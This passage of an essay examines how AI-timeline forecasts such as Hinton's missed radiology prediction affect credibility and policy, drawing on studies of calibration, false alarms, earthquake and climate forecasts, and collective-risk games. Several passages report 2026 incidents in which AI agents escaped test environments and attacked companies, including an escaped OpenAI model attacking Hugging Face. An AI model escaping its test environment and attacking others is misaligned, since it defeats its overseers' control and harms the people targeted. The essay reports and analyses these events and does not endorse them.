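The upper end of the range did very little to protect Hinton's reputation, even before the ten years had passed. The New Republic's essayist quoted the words "it might be 10 years" but still wrote, after eight years, that the prophecy had clearly not come true. The Decoder, covering a 2025 interview with Hinton, left out the 10 years and wrote that he had expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five. Huang, the head of Nvidia, cited the five-year figure on Joe Rogan's podcast, according to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*.

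Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps both numbers but changes "might be 10" to "10 at most", which turns a hedge into a firm limit. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (November 2026), Jones gives no number, only "soon". Jones contrasts the forecast with a shortage of some 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the results. Hinton now remembers saying "about 5 years". Quiroz-Gutierrez places him on stage at a machine-learning conference, but Hinton remembers a hospital lecture, which he had not thought of as a public statement, though people hold him to it anyway.

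People remembered the near end of Hinton's range and his certainty. This was partly his own doing, since he called the five years "completely obvious" and mentioned the 10 as an afterthought. Someone who had said "probably ten years, perhaps five" might have fared better, and Hinton's later ranges give both ends equal weight.

He also renewed the forecast in 2023, when, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. The essayist saw this as a reason for distrust and complained that such predictions "can always be updated" however often they fail.

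### Who paid for the mistake

Hinton has lost some arguments because of the missed forecast, but he still has an audience. A photograph with Jones's article shows him addressing a briefing on AI for US senators at the Capitol on 16 September 2026. The Decoder remarks that few people who make such predictions are held accountable. It is hard to judge how much the miss affected his standing, because his scientific prizes would have brought him invitations anyway, and nobody can observe how officials would have treated him if he had never mentioned radiologists.

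Commentators disagree about what Hinton's missed forecast about radiologists implies. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) used it to argue against "AI doomerism" in general. Less than two months later, in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, Dans (2026) separated the forecast from Hinton's broader views on AI, while noting that demand for radiologists had risen by 26%.

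The missed forecast also hurt some people who believed it. The New Republic's essayist knows at least a few who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. In Ma (2026), *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, Huang warns more generally that alarming forecasts can backfire by scaring students away from work the country needs.

The radiology case supports that complaint only weakly. The profession grew, and its training programmes are still among the most competitive in American medicine. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the shortage largely to demand, since the population is older, more people have insurance, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If medical schools had taken the advice, the damage would have been much worse. A radiologist trains for 10 or 11 years after college, so a student turned away in 2016 would be missing from hospitals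 about now.

### Huang's verdict on all the predictions

Huang used the case most aggressively in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, published on 23 September 2026. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a summary in Chinese by 冷眸 (2026), he brought up radiologists twice. The first time, he argued that automating the reading of scans does not abolish the radiologist's job, because reading scans is a task and the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. Radiology is good evidence for this argument.

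The second time, Klein had just asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society. Huang said he would tell Hinton that such talk was irresponsible, and cited the advice about radiologists as a prediction that had proved wrong (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Constantin also quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions."

The dates Hinton forecast for superhuman AI have not yet arrived, and he got the largest prediction of his career right. In Federalna's *Kum umjetne inteligencije* (2026), a Bosnian-language account of his October interview with the Guardian, he recalls that he and a few colleagues believed for decades that machines would achieve extraordinary results if they learned as brains do and had enough computing power.

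On a more charitable reading, Huang was saying that Hinton deserves less trust now because he was so sure and so wrong in 2016. This argument has some merit. In both cases Hinton extrapolated from fast progress in AI to consequences in a field he knew less well, and loss of control depends on companies, armies and laws as well as on algorithms. But in 2016 he also believed that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. His forecast was too early for radiologists and, by his own later judgement, much too late for AI in general, so a listener can't tell from these two errors whether to adjust his forecasts earlier or later.

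Missed dates do not fully explain Huang's criticism. The 10% to 20% figure covers decades, so its deadline has not passed and will not pass soon, but he still attacked it for having no basis in science or research, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he used the same word, "irresponsible", about predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years. A scientist who gave no dates would have met the same objection, but without the anecdote that made it memorable.

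Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and slower AI development would hurt his business. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* treats him as an executive arguing for his company's interests, though one who usually avoids provably false claims. His interest doesn't make the point about radiologists wrong, but his reaction is a poor guide to how an ordinary listener would respond, since he had strong reasons to reject the warning whatever Hinton's record. Huang also made a prediction of his own, telling Klein that AI would create more jobs than it destroys.

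### Hinton's reply

Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting, and used the example of a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He explained that he gives percentages to show that the risk is serious, although nobody can reliably say how large it is.

The bus comparison partly defends the risk figure. A 10% chance of disaster means a 90% chance of none, so a decade without one would not refute the estimate, and a passenger doesn't need to know when a bus will crash to stay off it. But Huang had asked where the number came from. Passengers would believe the 10% if it came from someone who had counted crashes or inspected the brakes. Scribner notes that Hinton himself still calls such estimates a "wild guess", so his case has to depend on his reasons for thinking the risk is serious, and the bus comparison doesn't provide any.

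He did give one in the same interview. He said people used to dismiss as science fiction the idea of AI agents that escape control and learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". He was referring to events such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. That is a better answer to Huang, but he is taking credit for foresight, which fits poorly with his statement that he wasn't predicting. His "couple of years to adapt", also from that interview, fits poorly with it too.

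With this reply, Hinton keeps the warning but gives up the forecast, at least for as long as he relies on it. If "5 to 20 years" only means that the matter is serious, then a late arrival doesn't make him wrong, but he also gets no credit for an arrival in 2035, and officials have no reason to plan around the numbers. Hinton would do better to defend the two claims separately. He could say that the danger is serious for reasons that don't depend on his record, and that his dates are rough estimates from someone who has been wrong about dates before.

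### Why certainty makes a miss expensive

Part of the penalty for a miss is simply good reasoning, and its proper size depends on how sure the forecaster was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a scientist is well calibrated or that he is right only half the time, whatever confidence he states. A forecast then fails. If the scientist had claimed 95%, a calibrated forecaster would have missed with probability 0.05 and a poor one with probability 0.5, so the listener's belief that he is calibrated should fall from 50% to

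0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If he had claimed 60%, it should fall only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. If he had claimed 50%, it should not fall at all.

On this reckoning, Hinton's radiology forecast hurt his credibility mainly because he called the outcome "completely obvious". His even odds on 2028–2043 would do him less harm than Bengio's 95% would do Bengio if the range is wrong, but they should earn him no credit if it is right.

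In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had participants judge witnesses in a mock trial. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if they had admitted being unsure of it. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one. In the experiments on hesitant advisers, saying "I am not sure" lowered their ratings at once. Tenney's results suggest that admitting doubt can still help forecasters, because it lowers their credibility slightly at first but protects it if the forecast fails.

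### False alarms about the weather

Weather forecasters have the most experience of issuing warnings that don't come true. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked participants to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salting the roads. If they did not salt and the roads froze, they paid a penalty several times the cost of salting, so salting was worthwhile even when frost was fairly unlikely.

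Some participants saw only a forecast temperature, while others also saw a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act on them. Willingness to act fell less among those who also saw the uncertainty, and they trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions overall.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn used the same kind of task to study false alarms. Participants received advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was needless. Frequent false alarms lowered trust and led to worse decisions. Modestly reducing false alarms did not measurably improve compliance or decisions, but adding the probability of freezing improved both. A forecaster worried about crying wolf may therefore gain more by stating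 the probability of an event than by warning slightly less often.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that a false alarm for one hurricane had little influence on whether coastal residents evacuated for another that same summer.

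All these people could learn from repetition. The road managers faced one cold night after another, and residents of tornado country hear warnings every spring. People who hear warnings about superhuman AI have no such series from which to work out a false-alarm rate, so they will have to take one from elsewhere, such as radiology, earlier scares about technology, or other people's forecasts about AI.

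### Just inside and just outside the range

Giving a wide range can make a forecaster less likely to be judged wrong afterwards. In *The Boundary Effect* (2018), Karl Halvor Teigen, Erik Løhre and Sigrid Møyner Hohle gave people forecasts of natural events, such as floods and volcanic eruptions, with a most likely value and a range around it, and then told them what had happened. Participants judged the forecast correct if the outcome fell inside the range or on its edge, and paid little attention to how far it was from the most likely value. When the same outcome fell outside a narrower range, they judged the forecast wrong, and more wrong the further outside it fell.

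Participants judged a forecast right or wrong by whether the outcome fell inside its range, even when the limits of that range were arbitrary. Forecasters could express the same forecast as a narrow range covering 50% of possible outcomes or a wide one covering 90%. An outcome outside the narrow range but inside the wide one would make the forecast seem wrong only if they had given the narrow range.

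An audience that behaved this way would give Hinton's 2023 range full credit if superhuman AI arrived in 2042, and call it wrong if it arrived in 2044. It would penalize wide ranges less than the interval score does, because that score adds a penalty for every year of width, but it would not excuse a range that missed. These experiments compared wide and narrow ranges but did not include single dates, so they don't show whether people judge a missed date more harshly than a missed range. They suggest that a range protects the forecaster mainly because it is less likely to be wrong.

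When the forecast described the upper limit as something that "can" happen, participants accepted outcomes beyond it as consistent with the forecast. If the predicted event takes more than 20 years, people might therefore be less likely to judge "It can take 20 years" wrong than "5 to 20 years", but the first wording also gives them less information.

### An earthquake eleven years late

The best-documented miss by a scientific forecast that gave a range of years and a probability was at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey calculated that the next was due in 1988, give or take about five years. The Survey endorsed the forecast, with roughly 95% confidence that the earthquake would come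 before 1993, and surrounded the village with instruments to record it.

The interval closed in January 1993 without an earthquake. It finally came on 28 September 2004.

Unlike "smarter than us in 5 to 20 years", the forecast gave a confidence level, a last date and an event that anyone could check, so the geologists could not argue that they had been right. James Savage, another scientist at the Survey, argued in *The Parkfield Prediction Fallacy* (1993) that their 95% confidence was too high because they had settled on one explanation of the past pattern and neglected others that fitted it about as well. The 1934 earthquake had already broken the pattern by coming only 12 years after the one before.

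The miss weakened the case that geologists can predict individual earthquakes. The Survey kept its instruments running anyway, and they recorded the earthquake in exceptional detail when it came in 2004. The miss did not persuade Californians that earthquakes were harmless, because they had other evidence of the danger, including the Loma Prieta earthquake, which killed 63 people in 1989. People who warn of superhuman AI depend more on being believed, because nobody has lived through the event they describe.

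### Fifty years of climate deadlines

Warnings of climate catastrophe resemble warnings about AI more closely. In *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 predictions gave a date with no mention of uncertainty.

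The predicted dates also moved later as time passed. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck compare the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf and worry that repeated failures make people unwilling to take the next forecast seriously. They also fear that the failures discredit sound science, since a forecast of rising seas can be right even if the disaster predicted from it never comes, perhaps because people built defences.

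Their collection shows that the forecasts failed, but not how many listeners stopped believing climate scientists as a result. Governments signed the main climate treaties during the same decades, so the failures did not make action impossible, but they may have slowed it, and they gave opponents a list to quote. Most of the public could not be expected to check which failed predictions came from climate scientists and which from campaigners or politicians.

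### The boy who cried wolf

In 2025 several people who take the risks of AI seriously began to worry about the same thing. One was Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy and a former member of OpenAI's board, who warned that very short timelines could set up a "boy who cried wolf" moment. Her worry depends on a chain of steps:

1. Some prominent people say that transformative or superhuman AI will arrive within a few years.
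2. Those years pass without it.
3. The public concludes that warnings about AI in general are unreliable, including those with longer ranges.
4. When the danger does come, officials ignore the people who see it.

There is already some evidence that a cautious scientist can lose credibility when a bolder colleague's forecast fails, even if the cautious scientist gave a wide range. According to Scribner, Huang said of those who warn of doom, not only Hinton, that "their track record is horrible". A Danish newspaper also confused individual forecasters when it mistakenly attributed Christiano's figure of three years to Hinton.

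The second step looks less likely than it did when Toner spoke. AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasts, and agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real companies. The AI Futures Project has sharply shortened its forecasts. People who gave short timelines in 2025 have so far gained credibility, and sceptics have lost some. These events are evidence of growing ability and poor control, but none of them is a takeover. If 2027 and 2028 pass without one, the forecasters will have more credibility to lose because so many people had started to listen to them.

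Others reply that a late warning costs more than a false one. Let *F* be the harm done by a false alarm, including the trust it uses up, and *L* the harm done by staying silent before a real disaster. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, warning is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + L).

If staying silent about a real danger would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a forecaster should give a warning whenever the danger's probability is above 10%. For a loss of control that, as Hinton puts it, gives people no second chance, the ratio is far higher and the threshold far lower.

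This is a strong reason to warn early. It doesn't justify stating a date with more confidence than the forecaster has, because false certainty raises *F* without making the warning any truer. Toner's worry also doesn't justify naming a later date than one believes. A scientist who privately expects superhuman AI in three years and says 15 to protect his reputation has misled the people who rely on him. Forecasting too late a date is an easy error to overlook. Hinton's old belief in a distant date may have delayed his warning by years, but no deadline passed to expose it, so it is a much less memorable example than his forecast about radiologists.

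The weather experiments suggest that forecasters can limit the harm false alarms do them by attaching a probability to the warning. Christiano's rough 10% for the next year has this protection, but it would weaken with repetition. If the risk really were 10% every year, the chance of ten quiet years in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of twenty would be about 12%. After twenty quiet years, listeners would have good reason to think the figure too high.

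## Whether an imprecise date weakens the case for acting

An official can believe a warning of "5 to 20 years" and still leave the problem to a successor. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether a range of years gives officials a good reason to act now. A separate question is whether people who hear a range actually do less than people who hear a date. The answers could differ, since people often ignore good reasons and act on bad ones.

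### Bengio's argument for starting early

Bengio set out the reasons in 2023, in a written dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. His argument has three premises.

1. Nobody can rule out that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years.
2. The harm could be vast, up to human extinction.
3. Societies adapt slowly, and governments take a long time to make and enforce rules.

Therefore governments should start preparing before anyone knows the date.

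The case for acting doesn't depend on a precise forecast. Bengio wrote that people might disagree with his range, but he didn't see how they could reject the possibility of an arrival within a few years. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio (2023) added that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, while decision-makers should take precautions despite uncertainty. On this view, scientists do their job by giving an honest range, and officials should act without waiting for a better one.

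Bengio's sceptic asks whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage, and that some rules don't depend on the details of the technology. His examples are proposals from the 1910s to control atomic power and a global regime for biological agents that covers any pathogen. For AI he suggests monitoring, tests of what systems can do, licensing, reporting requirements and audits. He concedes that regulation is hard when the exact danger is unknown, and refers to the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's course is easy to change while it is new but much harder to change by the time people know what harm it will do.

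This argument depends more than it may seem on institutions being slow. If governments could see the danger coming and put good safeguards in place within a month, they could safely wait.

### A safeguard that takes six years

Suppose that in mid-2023 a government is considering safeguards, including laws, inspectors and research, that take six years to build. It accepts the range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI but doesn't know whether to read it as covering 95% or 50% of the probability. The table uses the earlier lognormal curves for these two readings, both centred on 10 years, to show the chance that superhuman AI arrives before the safeguards are ready. It also shows the chance for a programme that takes two years.

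| Programme | Ready by | Chance of being late, 95% coverage | Chance of being late, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, started at once | Mid-2029 | 7% | 31% |
| Six years, started after a five-year wait | Mid-2034 | 61% | 54% |
| Two years, started at once | Mid-2025 | Under 0.1% | 6% |
| Two years, started after a five-year wait | Mid-2030 | 16% | 36% |

For the six-year programme, waiting is a bad choice on either reading. It raises the chance of being late by 53 percentage points at 95% coverage and by 23 points at 50%. Delay does more damage when the forecast is more confident because nearly all the probability on the 95% curve lies after the fifth year, so the programme would probably finish in time if it started promptly but not if it waited. On the 50% curve, a quarter of the probability falls in the first five years, when even a prompt start would be too late.

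How soon a government needs to start depends heavily on how slowly its institutions work. On the 95% curve, a government with a two-year programme could wait four years and still face the same 7% risk as one that began a six-year programme immediately.

By December 2026, three and a half of those years have passed. If AI overtakes the best human experts before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks quite possible, even a six-year programme begun in mid-2023 will finish too late. The uncertainty in the range was a reason to start such a programme early and to keep some faster measures in reserve.

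### Planning for the far end

An official could accept all this and still aim to be ready in 20 years, since the forecast allows it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the cost of being late compares with the cost of being early. Let *c* be the cost of each year that safeguards stand ready before they are needed, and *L* the cost of each year that they are missing after superhuman AI has arrived. The total expected cost is lowest if the government aims for the date *s* at which

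P(T < s) = c / (c + L),

where *T* is again the number of years until arrival. If a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, the right-hand side is 10%, and the government should aim for the date by which there is a 10% chance that AI has arrived. That is 6.4 years from mid-2023 on the 95% curve and only 2.7 years on the 50% curve. When lateness is the more expensive error, less certainty about the date calls for earlier readiness.

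An official who plans for 2043 is making the opposite bet. On the 95% curve, that date is right only for someone who thinks being ready a year too early is 39 times as bad as being ready a year too late. Few people would defend that ratio for a danger that might be irreversible. But preparation burdens today's budget and today's ministers, while the harm from being late may fall on somebody else, so planning for the latest date in a range can suit an official even if it isn't good for the country.

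### Expensive measures and feared events

Bengio's argument is weaker for measures that require large sacrifices or are hard to reverse. An audit requirement imposes some burden each year, but a government can relax it if the danger turns out to be distant. Each year that a ban on training more powerful systems lasts, people also go without whatever medicines and other benefits those systems would have produced. If superhuman AI is 20 years away, starting a ban 15 years too soon adds very little safety. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on the date, and a range as wide as Hinton's doesn't settle it.

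Some of Bengio's own proposals are demanding, and he accepts that they involve trade-offs. He wants to limit access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, keep the code of some powerful systems unpublished, and give international organisations control of the most powerful ones. His sceptic also worries that fear of extinction could lead to an authoritarian government that watches everyone, and Bengio agrees that people would have to work hard to prevent this. So both acting and not acting carry a risk of catastrophe that nobody can exclude, and a government can't choose between them by considering the worst case on only one side.

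A broader objection is that the same reasoning could justify action on any event that anyone fears. Almost nothing can be ruled out within a few years, and if the imagined harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a response. The sceptic in Bengio's dialogue says something like this when he proposes to ignore extinction because it is so uncertain. Bengio answers that an uncertain event isn't the same as an unlikely one. When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should try to clarify them.

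That answer saves the argument but changes the first premise. "Nobody can rule it out" is too weak, because it is equally true of an alien invasion. Bengio needs the stronger claim that an early arrival has a substantial probability, and his readers need some estimate of how likely such an AI is to do harm. He makes both claims, and his 95% curve gives an even chance of arrival within 10 years.

So the range of years is a fairly small part of the disagreement. In the example above, treating the range as 95% likely to contain the true year, instead of 50%, makes a prompt start about 2.3 times as valuable (53 points against 23). People's estimates of the risk that a superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of 100. Someone who puts that risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% will probably disagree about what to spend on safeguards even if both know the exact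 year.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Countries may not act even when they have good reasons to, particularly when each would rather let others pay. Economists have studied this with games in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip earned each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players made nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

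When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. Cooperation collapsed when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. These groups proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but bought only 77. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain target avoided the loss, and most of their members bought less than they had pledged.

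A player's sums explain the collapse. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the target could be any of 100 numbers, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by about one in 100, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Buying it makes no sense for one selfish player, although it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. If the target lies within a span of only 10 chips, the same chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer and pays for itself. The dividing line is a span of

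15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with three narrower ranges, each given to 100 students in groups of ten. With a target between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. The slightly wider range of 140 to 160 removed the incentive to cooperate, and no group avoided the loss.

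The players didn't know how much they had to do, but they knew exactly when they had to do it. A range of "5 to 20 years" expresses uncertainty about timing, so it need not have the same effect, even though it is far wider than 140 to 160 chips. The nearest equivalent in AI to the uncertain number of chips is that nobody knows how much testing, regulation or restraint would be enough to keep a superhuman system under control. An exact arrival date wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

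Better information can arrive while people are still deciding. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in Western Australia, in groups of six. Some groups knew from the start that the target was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and the researchers narrowed that range for some of these groups halfway through.

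| What players knew about the target | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed at halfway to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed at halfway to $108–$132 | 70% |

The narrowest range significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise from 30% to 70% of groups was not statistically significant, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. An imprecise warning of a danger point was therefore better than no warning, though worse than an exact one.

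### When nobody knows the deadline

Researchers have also tested an uncertain date with a fixed target, which is much closer to the situation Hinton and Bengio describe. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020), groups of six students in Brussels had to collect 120 units. Each player started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each round. If the group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left.

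Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For 14 others, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. For another 15, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. The average length was ten rounds in every case, and all the players knew this.

Players who didn't know the deadline gave more in the early rounds, and the more uncertain it was, the more they gave early. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a range encouraged delay. Giving early was also sensible, because a group that paced itself to finish in the tenth round would have run out of time in 56% of the games with mild uncertainty and 59% of those with high uncertainty.

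But giving earlier didn't make the groups more successful. More than 65% of those with a known deadline reached the target, and groups with mild uncertainty did about as well, but those with high uncertainty did worse. A group had to give 20 of a possible 24 units a round to be sure of reaching the target by the sixth round, compared with 12 a round in a ten-round game. Players hesitated to give that much when they couldn't be sure that the others would. Under uncertainty, more players also gave either less or more than their fair share of 20 units over the whole game. In the groups that succeeded without knowing the deadline, players tended to match what the others had given in the previous round.

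Mathematical models suggest that an exact date can itself cause delay. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated players who faced a loss at a fixed time put off contributing for as long as they could. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) then varied the timing of the loss. Their simulated players imitated the strategies that had earned the most. Waiting succeeded only when players knew when the loss would come and could eliminate the risk by contributing just beforehand. If the loss could happen in any round, or more than once, contributing early did better.

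A government that knew superhuman AI would arrive in June 2038 might well do nothing until about 2032. Perhaps officials do act on deadlines, but they often act just before them, which could be too late for a danger that takes years to prepare for.

The Brussels experiment is small, and its players had advantages that governments lack. They knew that the game would end, how likely a loss was and how much they had to contribute to prevent it. They also had to play until the final round, whereas politicians can leave the problem to their successors. The results are still evidence against the claim that an uncertain date by itself makes people delay acting. They suggest that the harder problem is persuading each player that the others will contribute.

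### What vague words cost a decision-maker

Besides a reason to act early, officials need probabilities to decide how much to spend and on what. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that foreign policy debates would be more informative if analysts added numbers to their verbal descriptions of uncertainty.

Before US-backed exiles launched their failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the American military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. The officer who wrote the phrase later believed it had helped cause the disaster.

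Friedman and colleagues then measured how much such phrases reduce accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence services. Participants had given percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each percentage as an intelligence report might. "We judge that" divides probabilities into two classes, the terms "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" divide them into three, and the standard list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" divides them into seven. The researchers then compared the rounded forecasts with what had happened.

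Rounding made the forecasts less accurate under all three schemes, for both near and distant events and for different kinds of questions. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using verbal phrases discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". Her colleague Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events.

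These researchers rounded probabilities, so their result counts against omitting the probability that the event falls within a range of years, not against using a wide range. Depending on that probability, an official deciding whether to pay for emergency measures in 2027 could face a 1% risk or a 22% risk. A scientist who says "5 to 20 years" without a probability hides that difference, as does anyone who rounds both figures to "unlikely".

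The forecasts in the tournament had to come true or fail within a few years so that they could be scored. For an event as unusual as the arrival of superhuman AI, a difference as small as that between 10% and 15% may still mean nothing, but one as large as that between 1% and 22% is harder to dismiss.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

Elected officials also respond to what worries voters. If exact or early dates strongly influenced policy, people who read that advanced AI was two years away should demand more from their governments than people who read that it was decades away.

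The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how the date in a forecast affects people's responses, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. The text named occupations from nursing to software engineering. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, so the nearest forecast date was about two years away. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

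Earlier dates generally didn't change how worried people were or how much they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more worried about unemployment than the group that read none, but they didn't change which policies people wanted.

A forecast date of 2060 produced more worry about job losses in the next decade than 2026 did. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers suspect many participants didn't believe the early date. If so, the implausibility of a very short forecast can cancel out its urgency. However, UC Merced's own news story about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. In both accounts, support for policies hardly changed.

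Menon and Zhang compared only single dates, so their results don't show whether "5 to 20 years" would have done better or worse than "2030". They also asked about jobs, and people may react differently to the prospect of losing control of AI. And in March 2024 nobody had yet read about AI agents breaking into companies, so participants in a repeat of the experiment now might well find 2028 more believable than the original participants found 2026.

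Many people expect artificial general intelligence much later than the scientists do, if at all. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% expected it at all, and most of those thought it was more than 20 years away. Even the far end of "5 to 20 years" would have been earlier than nearly everyone in that sample expected, so a wide range can still tell the public something new.

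The danger a warning names seems to matter more than the date it gives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and give less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. Two of the researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, and they were looking for messages that would mobilise people. However, their finding is consistent with a study of over 10,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, in which participants were more concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity.

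Recent events may have provided a present-day example of the distant danger. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the attack on Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI model, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and the study did not randomly assign participants to different messages. Still, an incident that has already happened shows people that the danger is real, which even an exact forecast date can't do.

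There may also be little support left to gain. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters polled that June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute campaigns for regulation, and its poll made people choose between two options, which tends to produce large majorities. But if most voters already favour controls, a date would have to make them care more. Trippenbach and colleagues found in 2025 that people in five countries ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. No experiment described here measured whether an arrival date changes that ranking or anyone's vote.

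### "Twelve years" to save the climate

Climate campaigners have tried the alternative to ranges on a large scale. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC projected that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%.

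According to the report, keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The Guardian reported this under a headline that gave the world 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and campaigners soon turned "12 years" into a slogan. The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in January 2019 that the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change. She later said nobody should have taken this literally.

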